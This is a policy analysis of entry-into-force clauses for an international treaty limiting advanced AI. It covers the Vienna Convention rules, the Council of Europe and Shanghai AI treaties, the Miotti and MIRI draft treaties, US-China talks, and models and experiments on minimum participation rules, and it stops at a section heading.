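# Entry-into-force conditions that require great powers to join an AI treaty

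## What is an entry-into-force condition, and what forms does it take?

An entry-into-force condition is the clause of a treaty that sets how many states, or which ones, must ratify it before it binds anyone. Many treaties require only a certain number of ratifications. Some require particular states to ratify, and until all of those states do, the treaty does not bind even the governments that have already ratified it. Negotiators of a treaty limiting advanced artificial intelligence would have to write such a clause and decide whether it should require ratification by the great powers, meaning the states whose absence would defeat the treaty's purpose. For AI, these are the United States and China, unless a text names others.

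The legal rules apply to treaties on any subject. Most of them come from a 1969 agreement on treaties, reprinted in full in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980). That convention itself needed thirty-five ratifications to enter into force, and did not take effect until January 1980.

### From negotiation to a binding treaty

Governments first adopt the treaty's text. Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention, this requires the consent of every state that took part in drafting it. At an international conference, it instead requires the votes of two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. Adoption settles the wording but does not bind any state to the treaty's main obligations. A conference could therefore adopt an AI treaty over a great power's objections without binding that power.

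Article 24(4) applies the provisions on ratification and entry into force from the day of adoption, because they are needed before the rest of the treaty takes effect. A badly chosen condition is awkward to fix, because states cannot use a treaty's own amendment procedure until the treaty is in force, as the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) points out. Governments that regret their condition therefore have to negotiate a further agreement.

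States next sign the treaty. A state that gives an ordinary ("simple") signature declares that it intends to take steps towards joining, but accepts none of the treaty's positive obligations. Some treaties bind a state on signature alone, but these are mostly between two states.

Ratification is a state's formal consent to be bound by a treaty, and it has a domestic stage and an international stage. Domestically, the government seeks whatever approval its constitution requires and passes any laws it will need to carry out the treaty, generally with no deadline. The head of state, head of government or foreign minister then signs an instrument of ratification, and the government deposits it with the depositary, the government or organisation that receives and records ratifications. Only the deposit counts internationally, so even if a parliament has approved a treaty, the state has not consented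 to it until the government deposits the instrument. States that missed the period for signing can usually consent in one step, called accession.

The International Law Commission, the United Nations' expert drafting body, concluded in its 1966 *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* that depositing a ratification immediately creates a legal bond with the other ratifying states, even before they have heard about it. This bond does not yet oblige the state to carry out the treaty. The Vienna Convention, which grew out of the draft, distinguishes a "contracting state", which has consented to the treaty whether or not it is in force, from a "party", for which the treaty is in force. A state can remain a contracting state for decades without becoming a party.

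A state that ratifies a treaty becomes a party only once the treaty enters into force. This requires enough ratifications, or the right ones, and most treaties then add a delay of between thirty days and twelve months so that governments can bring their laws into line and the depositary can notify everyone. After that, the treaty binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith under Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. According to United Nations notices, states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons on 7 July 2017, and the fiftieth ratification or accession came in on 24 October 2020. The treaty took effect for all of the first fifty states on 22 January 2021, regardless of when each had ratified.

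### What states owe during the wait

Before a treaty enters into force, Article 18 requires only that a state "refrain from acts which would defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty. This obligation binds a state that has signed subject to ratification until it makes clear that it will not join. It also binds a state that has ratified and is waiting for the treaty to enter into force, "provided that such entry into force is not unduly delayed".

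That proviso matters for any treaty that cannot enter into force without particular states. The International Law Commission added it because some treaties take a very long time to enter into force, or never do, and it thought the duty needed a time limit. Neither the commentary nor the Convention gives a number of years. As Article 18 is worded, the limit applies only to states that have ratified, so, oddly, the governments most committed to a stalled treaty are the ones whose interim duty may lapse through delay. To end its duty, a state that has only signed has to announce that it will not ratify. The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a handbook for treaty drafters, cites such notices from the United States and Israel about the International Criminal Court.

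The Commission had wanted the duty to begin earlier, from the moment a state agreed to negotiate. The final Article 18 begins at signature.

This would give an AI treaty little protection. Suppose the treaty capped the computing power (the capacity of the specialised chips used to train and run AI systems) that anyone could put into one system. A signatory could probably keep training systems above the cap until the treaty took effect, and other governments would have to show that the training defeated the purpose of the whole treaty, not just that it broke a rule not yet in force. States that want firmer commitments before then have to write them in, for instance by agreeing to apply the treaty provisionally.

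### When the treaty contains no condition

Under Article 24(1) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty enters into force in the manner and on the date that it specifies or that the negotiating states agree. If there is no such provision or agreement, Article 24(2) says that the treaty enters into force only once every negotiating state has consented to be bound. The International Law Commission considered this the only general presumption that existing practice justified.

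If a treaty does not specify how it enters into force, every state that negotiated it must consent to be bound first, so any one of them, however small, can block it. This is harmless in a treaty between only the United States and China, which could hardly start with one of them. The rule is nearly unworkable with a hundred states. According to the 2003 United Nations handbook, it had never applied to a treaty deposited with the Secretary-General, because universal participation is so hard to get. By 2012, every new multilateral treaty deposited there specified how or when it would enter into force.

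A clause requiring the United States and China to ratify creates two vetoes that would not exist if the treaty required only a certain number of ratifications. But it creates fewer vetoes than the default for a treaty with no entry-into-force clause, which gives every negotiating state a veto.

### The forms of condition

The most common clause requires a set number of ratifications. A 1956 convention on slavery needed two, the tobacco control convention of 2003 needed forty, and the Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, needed sixty. Drafters choose a high number to ensure broad acceptance before the treaty takes effect. But any state's ratification counts toward the total, so an AI treaty that required sixty could enter into force with sixty states that have no AI industry.

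Drafters can fix that by requiring the number to include specific states. The International Centre for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology, a research body founded by treaty in 1983, could not begin until twenty-four states, including its host country, had ratified the treaty. Amendments to the United Nations Charter similarly need ratification by two-thirds of the members, including all the permanent members of the Security Council, so the United States and China can each already veto any change to the Charter. A clause like this is a named-state condition, even if it identifies the states by role ("the host state") rather than by name.

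A looser version requires some members of a group to join, but no particular one. The convention that created the Intergovernmental Maritime Consultative Organization, the United Nations shipping agency, needed twenty-one states, including seven with at least a million gross tons of shipping each. One reluctant maritime power could not hold up the agency if seven others were willing. Geography can also define the group. A 1984 protocol on financing the monitoring of air pollution in Europe needed nineteen ratifications from inside the area it covered, so those of Canada and the United States did not count.

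At the strict end, a treaty can require every state on a list to ratify it before it enters into force. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty lists forty-four states and has never entered into force.

The remaining form, a share condition, requires the ratifying states to account together for a set share of some quantity, such as consumption or emissions. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, needed at least eleven ratifications from states that together represented two-thirds of estimated world consumption of those chemicals in 1986. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change used a share of carbon dioxide emissions. A share condition names no state, but it can still make one state's ratification necessary. Under the Montreal formula, a country responsible for more than a third of consumption could have blocked the treaty alone.

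Clauses often combine these forms. The International Cocoa Agreement of 2001 required at least five exporting countries with 80 per cent of listed exports, plus importing countries with 60 per cent of listed imports, so that neither side of the market would be regulated without the other. This balance was hard to achieve. When the United Nations published its handbook in 2003, five of the six cocoa agreements since 1972 had not definitively entered into force, and governments had to rely on provisional arrangements.

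According to the handbook, requiring particular categories of state to join ensures that those with a large interest in the subject, the main funders, or those "crucial for the implementation of the treaty" are in from the outset, but it also normally delays entry into force. The cocoa record supports the point about delay, but the comparison is rough. Treaties with demanding conditions also tend to deal with subjects on which states' interests conflict, so some of the delay would have happened under any clause.

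### The depositary's part

The treaty's depositary determines whether the condition has been met. Articles 76 and 77 of the Vienna Convention require it to act impartially, to check that each instrument is in proper form, and to tell states when the required ratifications have been deposited. The Secretary-General of the United Nations does this for more than 600 treaties. Governments can also be depositaries, and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has three: Britain, the Soviet Union (now Russia) and the United States. Cold War negotiators named several depositaries when they wanted every state to join but were unwilling to recognise certain governments.

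When a treaty lists the states that must join, checking whether the condition has been met is nearly clerical. A condition based on a measured quantity requires data, which the treaty may not supply. According to the United Nations summary of the Secretary-General's practice, the Secretary-General asked the chairman of the shipping agency's preparatory committee to confirm the tonnage of the seven fleets before announcing that the shipping convention had entered into force. The Montreal Protocol was harder to check because its threshold depended on 1986 consumption, and its text contained no figures for that year. The Secretary-General gave notice of its entry into force only after confirming, from data the parties supplied, that the ratifying states had crossed the threshold. They did so in time for the planned start on 1 January 1989. Tonnage and chemical sales are fairly easy to count,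 and states had no strong reason to hide them.

Even a simple count of ratifications can be disputed. A 1930 protocol on statelessness needed ten. When Fiji joined in 1973, it appeared to be the tenth, and the Secretary-General announced that the protocol would enter into force. But the Chinese government of the day had deposited one of the other nine ratifications with the League of Nations in 1935. The government in Beijing replied that it did not regard the act of "the defunct Government of China" as binding, and the Secretary-General withdrew the announcement. A state may generally withdraw its ratification before the condition is met, and it is then no longer counted. Withdrawing after the condition is met does not stop the treaty from entering into force.

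### Entry into force and participation

A treaty that has entered into force binds the states that joined it. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without that state's consent. A treaty rule can come to bind outsiders as customary law if states generally come to accept it as law, but nobody drafting an AI treaty could count on that. The nuclear weapons prohibition treaty has been in force since 2021, but none of the states that possess nuclear weapons is a party, so it puts no legal limit on any existing warhead.

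A treaty has to meet its entry-into-force condition only once. Under Article 55, a treaty does not end merely because its membership later falls below the number that brought it into force, unless the text provides otherwise. A clause naming the United States and China would guarantee that both were parties when the treaty took effect, but not that they would stay. If one of them lawfully withdrew a year later, the remaining parties would still be bound unless the drafters had provided for that.

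Negotiators of an AI treaty could require only a set number of ratifications. The treaty could then enter into force within a few years, but the United States and China might stay outside and keep developing the systems it was meant to limit. If negotiators instead required both countries to ratify, no state would have to accept limits before those two did, but the treaty would never take effect if either of them never ratified.

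## Does any AI treaty or draft treaty require the great powers to join?

Governments have signed at least two treaties devoted to AI. One, from the Council of Europe, can enter into force without the United States or China. The other creates an AI organisation in Shanghai, and its entry-into-force condition does not seem to be public. Neither is meant to limit how capable AI systems become.

Treaties that would cap or stop the development of more powerful AI exist only as researchers' drafts. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes one that any two states could bring into force. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, has published two versions of another. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of the 2025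 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reworked it in November 2025. Neither version has an entry-into-force clause.

| Instrument | Date | Condition for entry into force | States named in the condition | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Opened for signature September 2024 | Five ratifications, at least three from Council members | None | 21 signatories and one ratification in October; not in force |
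| Agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization | Signed July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | 38 founding members; approved by China's legislature |
| Miotti's draft | 2023 | Two ratifications, then 60 days | None | Proposal only |
| MIRI's first version | 2025 | No clause | None, though five powers have reserved council seats | Proposal only |
| MIRI's second version | November 2025 | No clause | None, though the United States and China form the council | Proposal only |

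### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its AI convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three from Council members.

In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed twenty-one signatories to the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, and China was not among them. Fifteen of the signatories are Council members, and the other six are Canada, the European Union, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

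Only the European Union had ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026. Its ratification counts toward the five required but not toward the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the Union is not a member. The convention therefore needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from members. Andorra, Liechtenstein, San Marino and Uruguay could supply all four. If they did, the convention would enter into force with the European Union as the only party with a significant role in the AI industry.

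The United States signed the convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. If the United States ratified, it would count toward the five ratifications required, but the convention can enter into force without it. The only requirement about which states ratify is that a few of them must be members of the Council.

More than two years after it opened for signature, the convention had one of the five ratifications it needs. Ratification has been slow even though no single state can block its entry into force. The European Union, which had its own AI law in place by June 2024, took twenty months to ratify the convention after signing it.

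The convention would do little to restrain advanced AI even if both great powers joined. It deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it lets each government choose how to handle private companies, which build most of the leading systems. According to declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database, Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies directly, and the European Union will do so through its AI Act, but Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". The United States could ratify the convention and make the same choice as Ukraine.

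### The Shanghai agreement

China initiated the other treaty and hosts the organisation it creates, the World AI Cooperation Organization. This is to be an independent intergovernmental body that promotes cooperation on AI and its global governance. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) that representatives of 29 countries had signed the treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The ministry named Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the signatories, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela.

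Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

China's legislature approved the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation on 6 November 2026, in a one-sentence decision (Beijing Daily, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify and that the organisation had 38 founding members, but he still described it as in preparation (Yicai, *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺*, 2026). Neither report mentions China depositing an instrument of ratification, which is the step that counts internationally.

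The agreement's entry-into-force condition is unknown. Searches in English, Chinese and Russian found no copy of the agreement, and the condition does not appear in the ministry's account of the signing or the legislature's decision. The agreement might require a set number of ratifications, or China's in particular.

A requirement that China ratify would not be surprising. The biotechnology centre's treaty had a similar clause for its host country, and an organisation based in Shanghai can hardly open without Chinese consent. Such a clause would be a named-state condition, but a harmless one, because China is the treaty's main sponsor. The clause would also have nothing to do with limiting AI. The spokesman said the organisation would concentrate on practical cooperation and building capacity in developing countries.

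China approved the treaty less than four months after signature. Domestic approval in China can evidently be quick when the leadership wants a treaty, although this one seems to require little of the country.

The two treaties have mostly different signatories, though Georgia has signed both. The United States has signed the European treaty and China has signed the Shanghai one. The reports that name signatories to the Shanghai agreement do not mention the United States. Neither treaty yet includes both great powers, and neither would be a natural place for a clause that named them both.

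### A draft that any two states could start

Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, wrote a complete treaty, including the final clauses that other drafters leave out. Article XIII opens it to all states and makes the Secretary-General of the United Nations the depositary. The treaty enters into force 60 days after the second ratification. A state that joins later is bound 30 days after depositing its instrument.

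The treaty's main rule bans AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold", which starts at 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs while training a system. Developers of systems above 10^21 FLOP would have to show that they follow safety regulations.

Any two states can bring the treaty into force by ratifying it. This threshold would work very well if the United States and China ratified first, because the cap would bind both within about two months and no third country could delay it. But Andorra and San Marino could also bring the treaty into force, and the cap would then bind only two states that have no AI industry.

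Article II would also require those first members to prohibit the development, possession and use of systems above the threshold. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that companies had trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. A small country that ratified early would have to ban all of these at home, while American and Chinese companies went on building better ones. The low condition for entry into force is easy to meet on paper, but the states most likely to ratify first have little reason to do so.

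Another difficulty is that small states, if they go first, would shape the regime without the great powers. The parties are to meet in Geneva within a year of entry into force, and at least annually after that, to review the thresholds. They also have to negotiate the creation of an international agency, which would later adjust those thresholds. A great power considering joining in the fifth year might ask to renegotiate what the others had decided, or stay out.

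Until the agency exists, Miotti's draft relies on each party to enforce the rules at home and to report suspected dangerous development to the United Nations Security Council. The United States and China can each veto Security Council action, whether or not they have joined the treaty.

### A draft built around two states

Scher and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach. Their agreement would stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until it could be done safely. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for those above 10^22. Each party must also move into monitored facilities any cluster of AI chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

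The United States and China would run almost all of the agreement. They are the only initial members of the Executive Council, which decides by consensus. The council appoints the head of the agreement's technical body, and either member can veto that body's decisions. Council members pay the regular budget. The council must approve any short-notice inspection of a suspected site and any amendment. A training run above the lower threshold needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.

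In practice this agreement cannot operate without both the United States and China, and its commentary states that both would have to be parties for any agreement to be viable. If it took effect for the United States and forty other countries but not for China, nobody could lawfully approve a medium-sized training run in any of the forty-one, because no Chinese inspector would be there to sign. The United States would be the only working member of the council, so it could make consensus decisions alone. The other forty governments would probably not have ratified on those terms.

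Yet none of the fifteen articles provides for this. They range from the agreement's purpose to withdrawal from it, but none covers signature, ratification or entry into force, or names a depositary.

Several rules depend on the missing date:

- Parties have 120 days from entry into force to find their chip clusters, register them and move them into declared facilities.
- Any further training of a model that existed before entry into force falls under a limit of 10^23 FLOP, ten times stricter than the limit for a new model.
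- The first review conference takes place three years after entry into force.

The first of these has a flaw that a proper set of final clauses would probably have prevented. The 120 days run from the day the agreement takes effect, and the draft sets no later starting date for states that join afterward. Read literally, it would put a country that joined in the third year in breach on its first day. Miotti's draft avoids this problem for its general obligations by giving each late joiner a separate date.

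The rule on older models also gives companies a reason to finish their largest training runs before the agreement takes effect. Models that exist by then can stay in use, although developers could improve them only within the tighter limit. The longer the gap between signature and entry into force, the more of these models there would be. Scher and colleagues warn that if AI becomes much more capable before an agreement starts, monitoring its use gets harder and might become impossible.

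#### What the default rule would do

The draft has no entry-into-force clause, so it would fall under the default rule, which requires every negotiating state to consent. The great powers would therefore have to join only if they helped negotiate it.

MIRI's *Summary* describes the draft as a bilateral agreement between the United States and China that other nations would join later. If only those two negotiated it, omitting a clause that names them would do no harm, because the default rule would also require both to join.

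The full proposal is less definite, leaving open whether the agreement would be bilateral and which other countries would sit on the council. It also predicts that the permanent members of the Security Council, and other states with large economies or armed forces, will join only if it suits their interests. Some of those governments would surely ask to help write the text. If twenty states negotiated the agreement, the United States and China could both ratify it and still have to wait for the other eighteen to ratify, including any with no advanced AI industry.

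The negotiators could prevent this by adding one sentence saying that the agreement enters into force once the United States and China have both ratified it. If twenty states were negotiating, the other eighteen could then no longer block entry into force by declining to ratify.

The draft also lacks an accession clause, although Scher and colleagues want as many countries as possible to join. Under Article 15 of the Vienna Convention, a state that did not sign a treaty can accede only if the treaty allows it or the states concerned agree. The draft also does not specify whether a signature is enough to bind a state or whether ratification must follow.

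#### The earlier version

MIRI's first version gave far less power to the two leading states. It set up an agency with a conference of all the parties, where each had one vote, and a fifteen-member Executive Council. Five of the council's seats belonged to the permanent members of the UN Security Council: Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States. The parties would elect the other ten members from across different regions. Most decisions needed a simple majority, and all parties shared the costs.

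This council could have met, appointed a director and ordered inspections even if the great powers, which held its five permanent seats, had all stayed away. Its quorum was two-thirds of the members, or ten, and the other ten seats were elected.

A treaty like that would suit an ordinary numerical condition, such as forty or sixty ratifications. But the first version has no entry-into-force clause either, so if the whole international community negotiated it, any government could block it. It would therefore have been harder to bring into force than the other version, even though it depended less on the great powers.

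By November the council had shrunk from fifteen seats to two. Scher and colleagues explain that the agreement can adapt faster when few parties have to approve a change, and that the new structure reflects who holds power over AI. The change also brought the draft close to requiring named states to join in practice, though the text contains no such condition.

The omission doesn't show that the drafters decided against such a condition. The first version came with a warning that its authors were "not well-versed in international law", and both versions are illustrations for governments to rewrite. Still, Miotti and MIRI both borrowed language on reviews and withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, but left out the clause that kept it from entering into force until Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States had ratified it.

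### Talks between the United States and China

Scher and colleagues judged that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to halt AI development. The only agreement they cite between the two countries is a narrow 2024 understanding that restricts AI control over nuclear weapons.

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but did not describe any, and the Chinese account mentioned keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December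 2026).

Neither government has announced a draft treaty. There is nothing yet to sign, so neither has even the light interim duty that a signature would create. A dialogue and an incident channel might lead to a treaty, and they resemble early steps in MIRI's staged plan, but they do not limit what either country may build.

The most specific commitment from the Shenzhen talks concerns weapons. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Both countries could keep that commitment and still train larger models. Voice of America reported in November 2026 that the agreement does not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

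## Why would an AI treaty wait for the United States and China?

Scher and colleagues treat the United States and China as essential to any halt in AI development, because most frontier development happens there. A treaty would therefore need both countries eventually, but other governments could start without them and hope that they follow. The case for binding nobody until both have joined depends on what would happen in the meantime.

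### What a partial pause would achieve

If one country stops training larger AI systems, its competitors can continue. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused and nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up, probably in a couple of years.

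These figures measure how long an outsider would need to reach the point where the others had stopped. They do not predict when anyone would build superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues write that it is unclear how far superintelligence is from the current frontier. The estimates will also change as the gap between countries does. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American security think tank, still described China as behind in July 2026, both in leading models and in the hardware to run them.

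An outsider could catch up with less computing power than the leaders had used. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third of the previous year's amount. At that rate, a developer could reach the leaders' old level after two years with about a ninth of the computation.

They believe superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so a treaty covering half the world's developers would delay the danger rather than halve it. They think a halt may have to last decades, though a six-month delay might be worthwhile if safety research needed only a few more months. By their figures, a treaty without China would achieve very little, and one that never grew beyond the United States and China would not last long enough. Requiring both powers to join before the treaty takes effect addresses the first problem,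 but the parties would still have to bring in other countries afterward.

### Why neither rival would go first

Suppose a treaty capping AI training could take effect after any five countries ratified it, and the United States was the fifth. The cap would soon bind American companies, while China could ratify the next year or never. A small state with no AI industry does not face this risk, so a condition that suits most governments may be unacceptable to the United States and China, whose restraint matters most.

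A named-state condition removes this risk. The United States could deposit its ratification first, and American companies could go on training large systems until China deposited its own. Apart from the light interim duty described earlier, the treaty would bind neither country until both had ratified, so each government would in effect be promising to stop if the other did.

*Reaching for the Threshold* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, describes how states often fail to act together because they are unsure whether others are willing to, and how participation thresholds address that doubt. An American or Chinese leader would mainly be unsure about the other country's government, so a threshold that required sixty states without naming them would do little to resolve the doubt.

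The cost to business is another reason for the two countries to start together. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would hurt the industry and financial markets, and that the United States would give up its technological lead. In an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher compared the stakes with those of the Montreal Protocol. Yearly sales of ozone-damaging chemicals were around $10 billion at the time of that treaty, while Nvidia's shares alone were worth $4 trillion in 2025. These measures aren't directly comparable, and Scher put the difference between the industries at roughly thirtyfold. If American limits began in January and Chinese ones in December, Chinese companies would have eleven months to take customers from American rivals that had stopped improving their products.

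A common starting date prevents that, but the country that is ahead still gives up more by stopping. American critics of a treaty emphasize this.

### Why other governments might follow

Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly every other state. The coalition could offer security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, threaten sanctions, and refuse to export AI chips and chipmaking machines to countries that stayed out. Sixty governments with no AI industry would have few of these inducements, and their treaty would look to many like a demand that other countries stop.

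This forecast assumes that the two powers are themselves very worried about superintelligence. A large membership can also give a treaty authority. A hundred ratifications might put pressure on Washington and Beijing, but under a strict named-state condition, those governments would have no treaty in force to cite.

### The theory of minimum participation

Economists have studied a similar problem in environmental treaties since the early 1990s. Every country gains when others cut pollution, but each pays for its own cuts. *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods* (Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt, 2012) describes the early models, including Scott Barrett's, as pessimistic because usually only a few countries join and stay if a treaty can start at any size. Economists later studied whether the outcome could be improved by a minimum participation rule, an entry-into-force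 condition that sets how many countries must join.

A small example shows how an entry-into-force condition works. Ten states can each restrain their AI development. A state that does so loses 4 units of benefit, but its restraint gives every state, including itself, 1 unit. A state that restrains itself alone therefore ends up 3 units worse off. If all ten restrain themselves, each loses 4 units and receives 10, so each ends up 6 units better off.

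Without a participation rule, the ten states would probably not all restrain themselves. A state that dropped out while the other nine carried on would receive 9 and bear no burden, compared with 6 if it stayed in. Whatever the others do, each state is better off by 3 if it does not restrain itself. If all ten reason this way, none restrains itself and each ends up with zero.

Now suppose that the treaty binds nobody until all ten states have ratified. A state that refuses can no longer benefit from the other nine's restraint, because its refusal leaves them unbound too. If the other nine have ratified, it gains 6 by joining and nothing by refusing. Ratifying is also safe, because the state isn't bound if any other state refuses.

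If the treaty needs only five ratifications, the five members each receive 5, give up 4 and gain 1, while the five outsiders gain 5 each. None of the five will refuse to join if its refusal would stop the treaty from taking effect. But no sixth state will join, because it would gain 2 as a member and already gains 5 as an outsider. The ten states together gain 30, half of what they would gain under the stricter rule. Each state would rather be an outsider, so all ten may wait for five others to join.

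McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, calculate the smallest treaty worth joining by dividing the cost by the benefit. Here that gives four members, who would just break even. They also show why self-interested states should choose the ten-state rule if they vote on the threshold first. Under a five-state rule, a state that doesn't know whether it will be a member has an even chance of gaining 1 inside the treaty or 5 outside it, so it expects 3, compared with 6 under the ten-state rule.

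The rule does not guarantee success. If no other state is going to ratify, a state has no reason to do so, because its ratification alone changes nothing. Gerber and colleagues prove that "nobody joins" remains a possible stable outcome under every rule they study. They add that this outcome may be fragile, since a state loses nothing by ratifying a treaty that never takes effect. But real governments lose the political effort they spend on getting a treaty approved at home.

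In the model, joining is also final. In practice, one of the ten could ratify, wait for the treaty to take effect, then lawfully withdraw and collect its 9. The entry-into-force condition keeps states from free-riding only at the start, so the treaty's withdrawal clause has to keep them from doing it later.

### Why names can matter more than numbers

Restraint by a leading AI power matters more than restraint by another country. Suppose each of the ten states still loses 4 by restraining itself, but every state now receives 4 from the restraint of each of the two great powers and only 0.25 from that of each of the other eight. If all ten restrain themselves, each still receives 10, for a net gain of 6. The results for a smaller group now depend heavily on which states are in it.

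| States that restrain themselves | Gain of each member | Gain of each outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small states | −2.75 | 1.25 | −7.5 |
| All eight small states | −2 | 2 | −12 |
| One great power and four small states | 1 | 5 | 30 |
| Both great powers and three small states | 4.75 | 8.75 | 67.5 |
| Both great powers only | 4 | 8 | 72 |
| All ten | 6 | none outside | 60 |

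Any five small states could bring a five-ratification treaty into force, but each would lose, because their combined restraint gives each state only 1.25 while each of the five gives up 4. Each would still lose if all eight small states joined. Small states that understood this would not ratify until they were confident that the great powers would join.

A rule that only counts how many states join also lets a small state take a great power's place. With both powers and three small states in the treaty, each power gains 4.75. If one power stays out and a fourth small state joins instead, the absent power gains 5 and contributes nothing, so it would do slightly better by waiting for the small state to join.

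If the treaty's entry-into-force clause names both powers, no other country can substitute for either, so each power's benefit depends on its own ratification. In this example, each gains 4 if both join and nothing if it refuses. Without the clause, a power would have no reason to prefer joining, because it would gain 4 from the other's restraint whether it took part or not.

*Flexible Integration*, an economic model by Harstad, supports a selective approach more generally. In the model, rigid cooperation by everyone is an extreme remedy for free-riding, and mandatory and minimum participation rules are generally better. In the example, a treaty of the two powers alone produces a larger total gain than a treaty of all ten, because each small state would give up 4 to create benefits worth 2.5 across the whole group.

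That last result depends heavily on the numbers. A country with no AI industry would give up much less than 4 by accepting a cap. *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* (Weikard, Wangler and Freytag, 2015) also models unequal countries, and in that model requiring everyone to join would be efficient. The example also assumes that the powers' restraint keeps its value whatever the others do. If the next developer would catch up in a couple of years, that value would shrink with time, and the small states' participation would become worth much more.

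In the example, the two powers get 4 each and the eight outsiders get 8. A purely self-interested power would accept this, since 4 is better than nothing. Experiments with people suggest that some would refuse.

### What happened in the laboratory

McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund put 72 people into groups of six for twenty rounds. In each round, the group voted on how many members an agreement would need to take effect. Each person then decided whether to join, seeing the others' choices as they came in. Joining cost a member 10 units, but only if the agreement reached its threshold. In the simplest version, every contribution paid 4.5 units to each of the six.

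When all six contributions were valuable, agreements formed in 85 per cent of rounds. Groups usually voted to require all six members, and when they did, the agreement formed 95 per cent of the time. Overall, groups earned 87.5 per cent of the maximum possible. In three earlier experiments with similar incentives but no minimum membership, groups earned between 22 and about 60 per cent of the maximum.

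In other sessions only the first three contributions had any value, so the best agreement had three members and three free-riders. Agreements formed in 47.5 per cent of these rounds. Groups adopted the three-member rule 59 times but failed to form the agreement in 31 of those cases, usually because somebody whose membership was needed refused to join. In 18 of the 31 failures, the person who blocked the agreement had voted for the rule.

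These people lost money by refusing. In the simplest version, a member of a three-person agreement finished the round with 13.5 units and an outsider with 23.5, while everyone had 10 if the agreement failed. The blockers gave up the 3.5-unit difference, apparently because they would not accept a deal that paid free-riders so much more. In the example's two-power treaty, members also bear the burden while outsiders gain more.

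Gerber and colleagues tested simpler rules on 196 students in Hamburg, who played in groups of four for ten rounds. Each student had 20 units and could join an institution that forced its members to contribute all of them. Every unit contributed returned 0.4 to each of the four students. The groups differed in how many students had to join for the institution to take effect.

| Rule | Rounds in which an institution formed | Average contribution, out of 20 |
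|---|---|---|
| All four must join | 57% | 13.6 |
| At least three must join | 44% | 9.3 |
| All four, then three if that fails | 53% | 12.4 |

The differences in how often institutions formed were not statistically significant, so neither the strict rule nor the three-person rule, which needed fewer people, clearly made agreement more likely. Average contributions were higher under the strict rule than under the three-person rule because the institutions that formed under it had four members.

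In the last group, students were less willing to fall back on a three-person institution after failing to form one of four than when three had been the rule from the beginning. Gerber and colleagues suggest that students took the failure as a sign that somebody meant to free-ride. On fairness, they interpret their results differently from McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund. Many of their groups accepted an institution with one free-rider, which they take as evidence that strong dislike of inequality is not widespread.

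Both experiments support a demanding threshold when everyone's contribution matters. Their results are much less clear for a treaty in which two members make most of the contribution. Neither experiment tested a rule that required particular players to join, which would have ended the competition over who could stay out. The participants were also students playing for small sums, without pressure from voters, generals or shareholders.

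### Joining is not the same as complying

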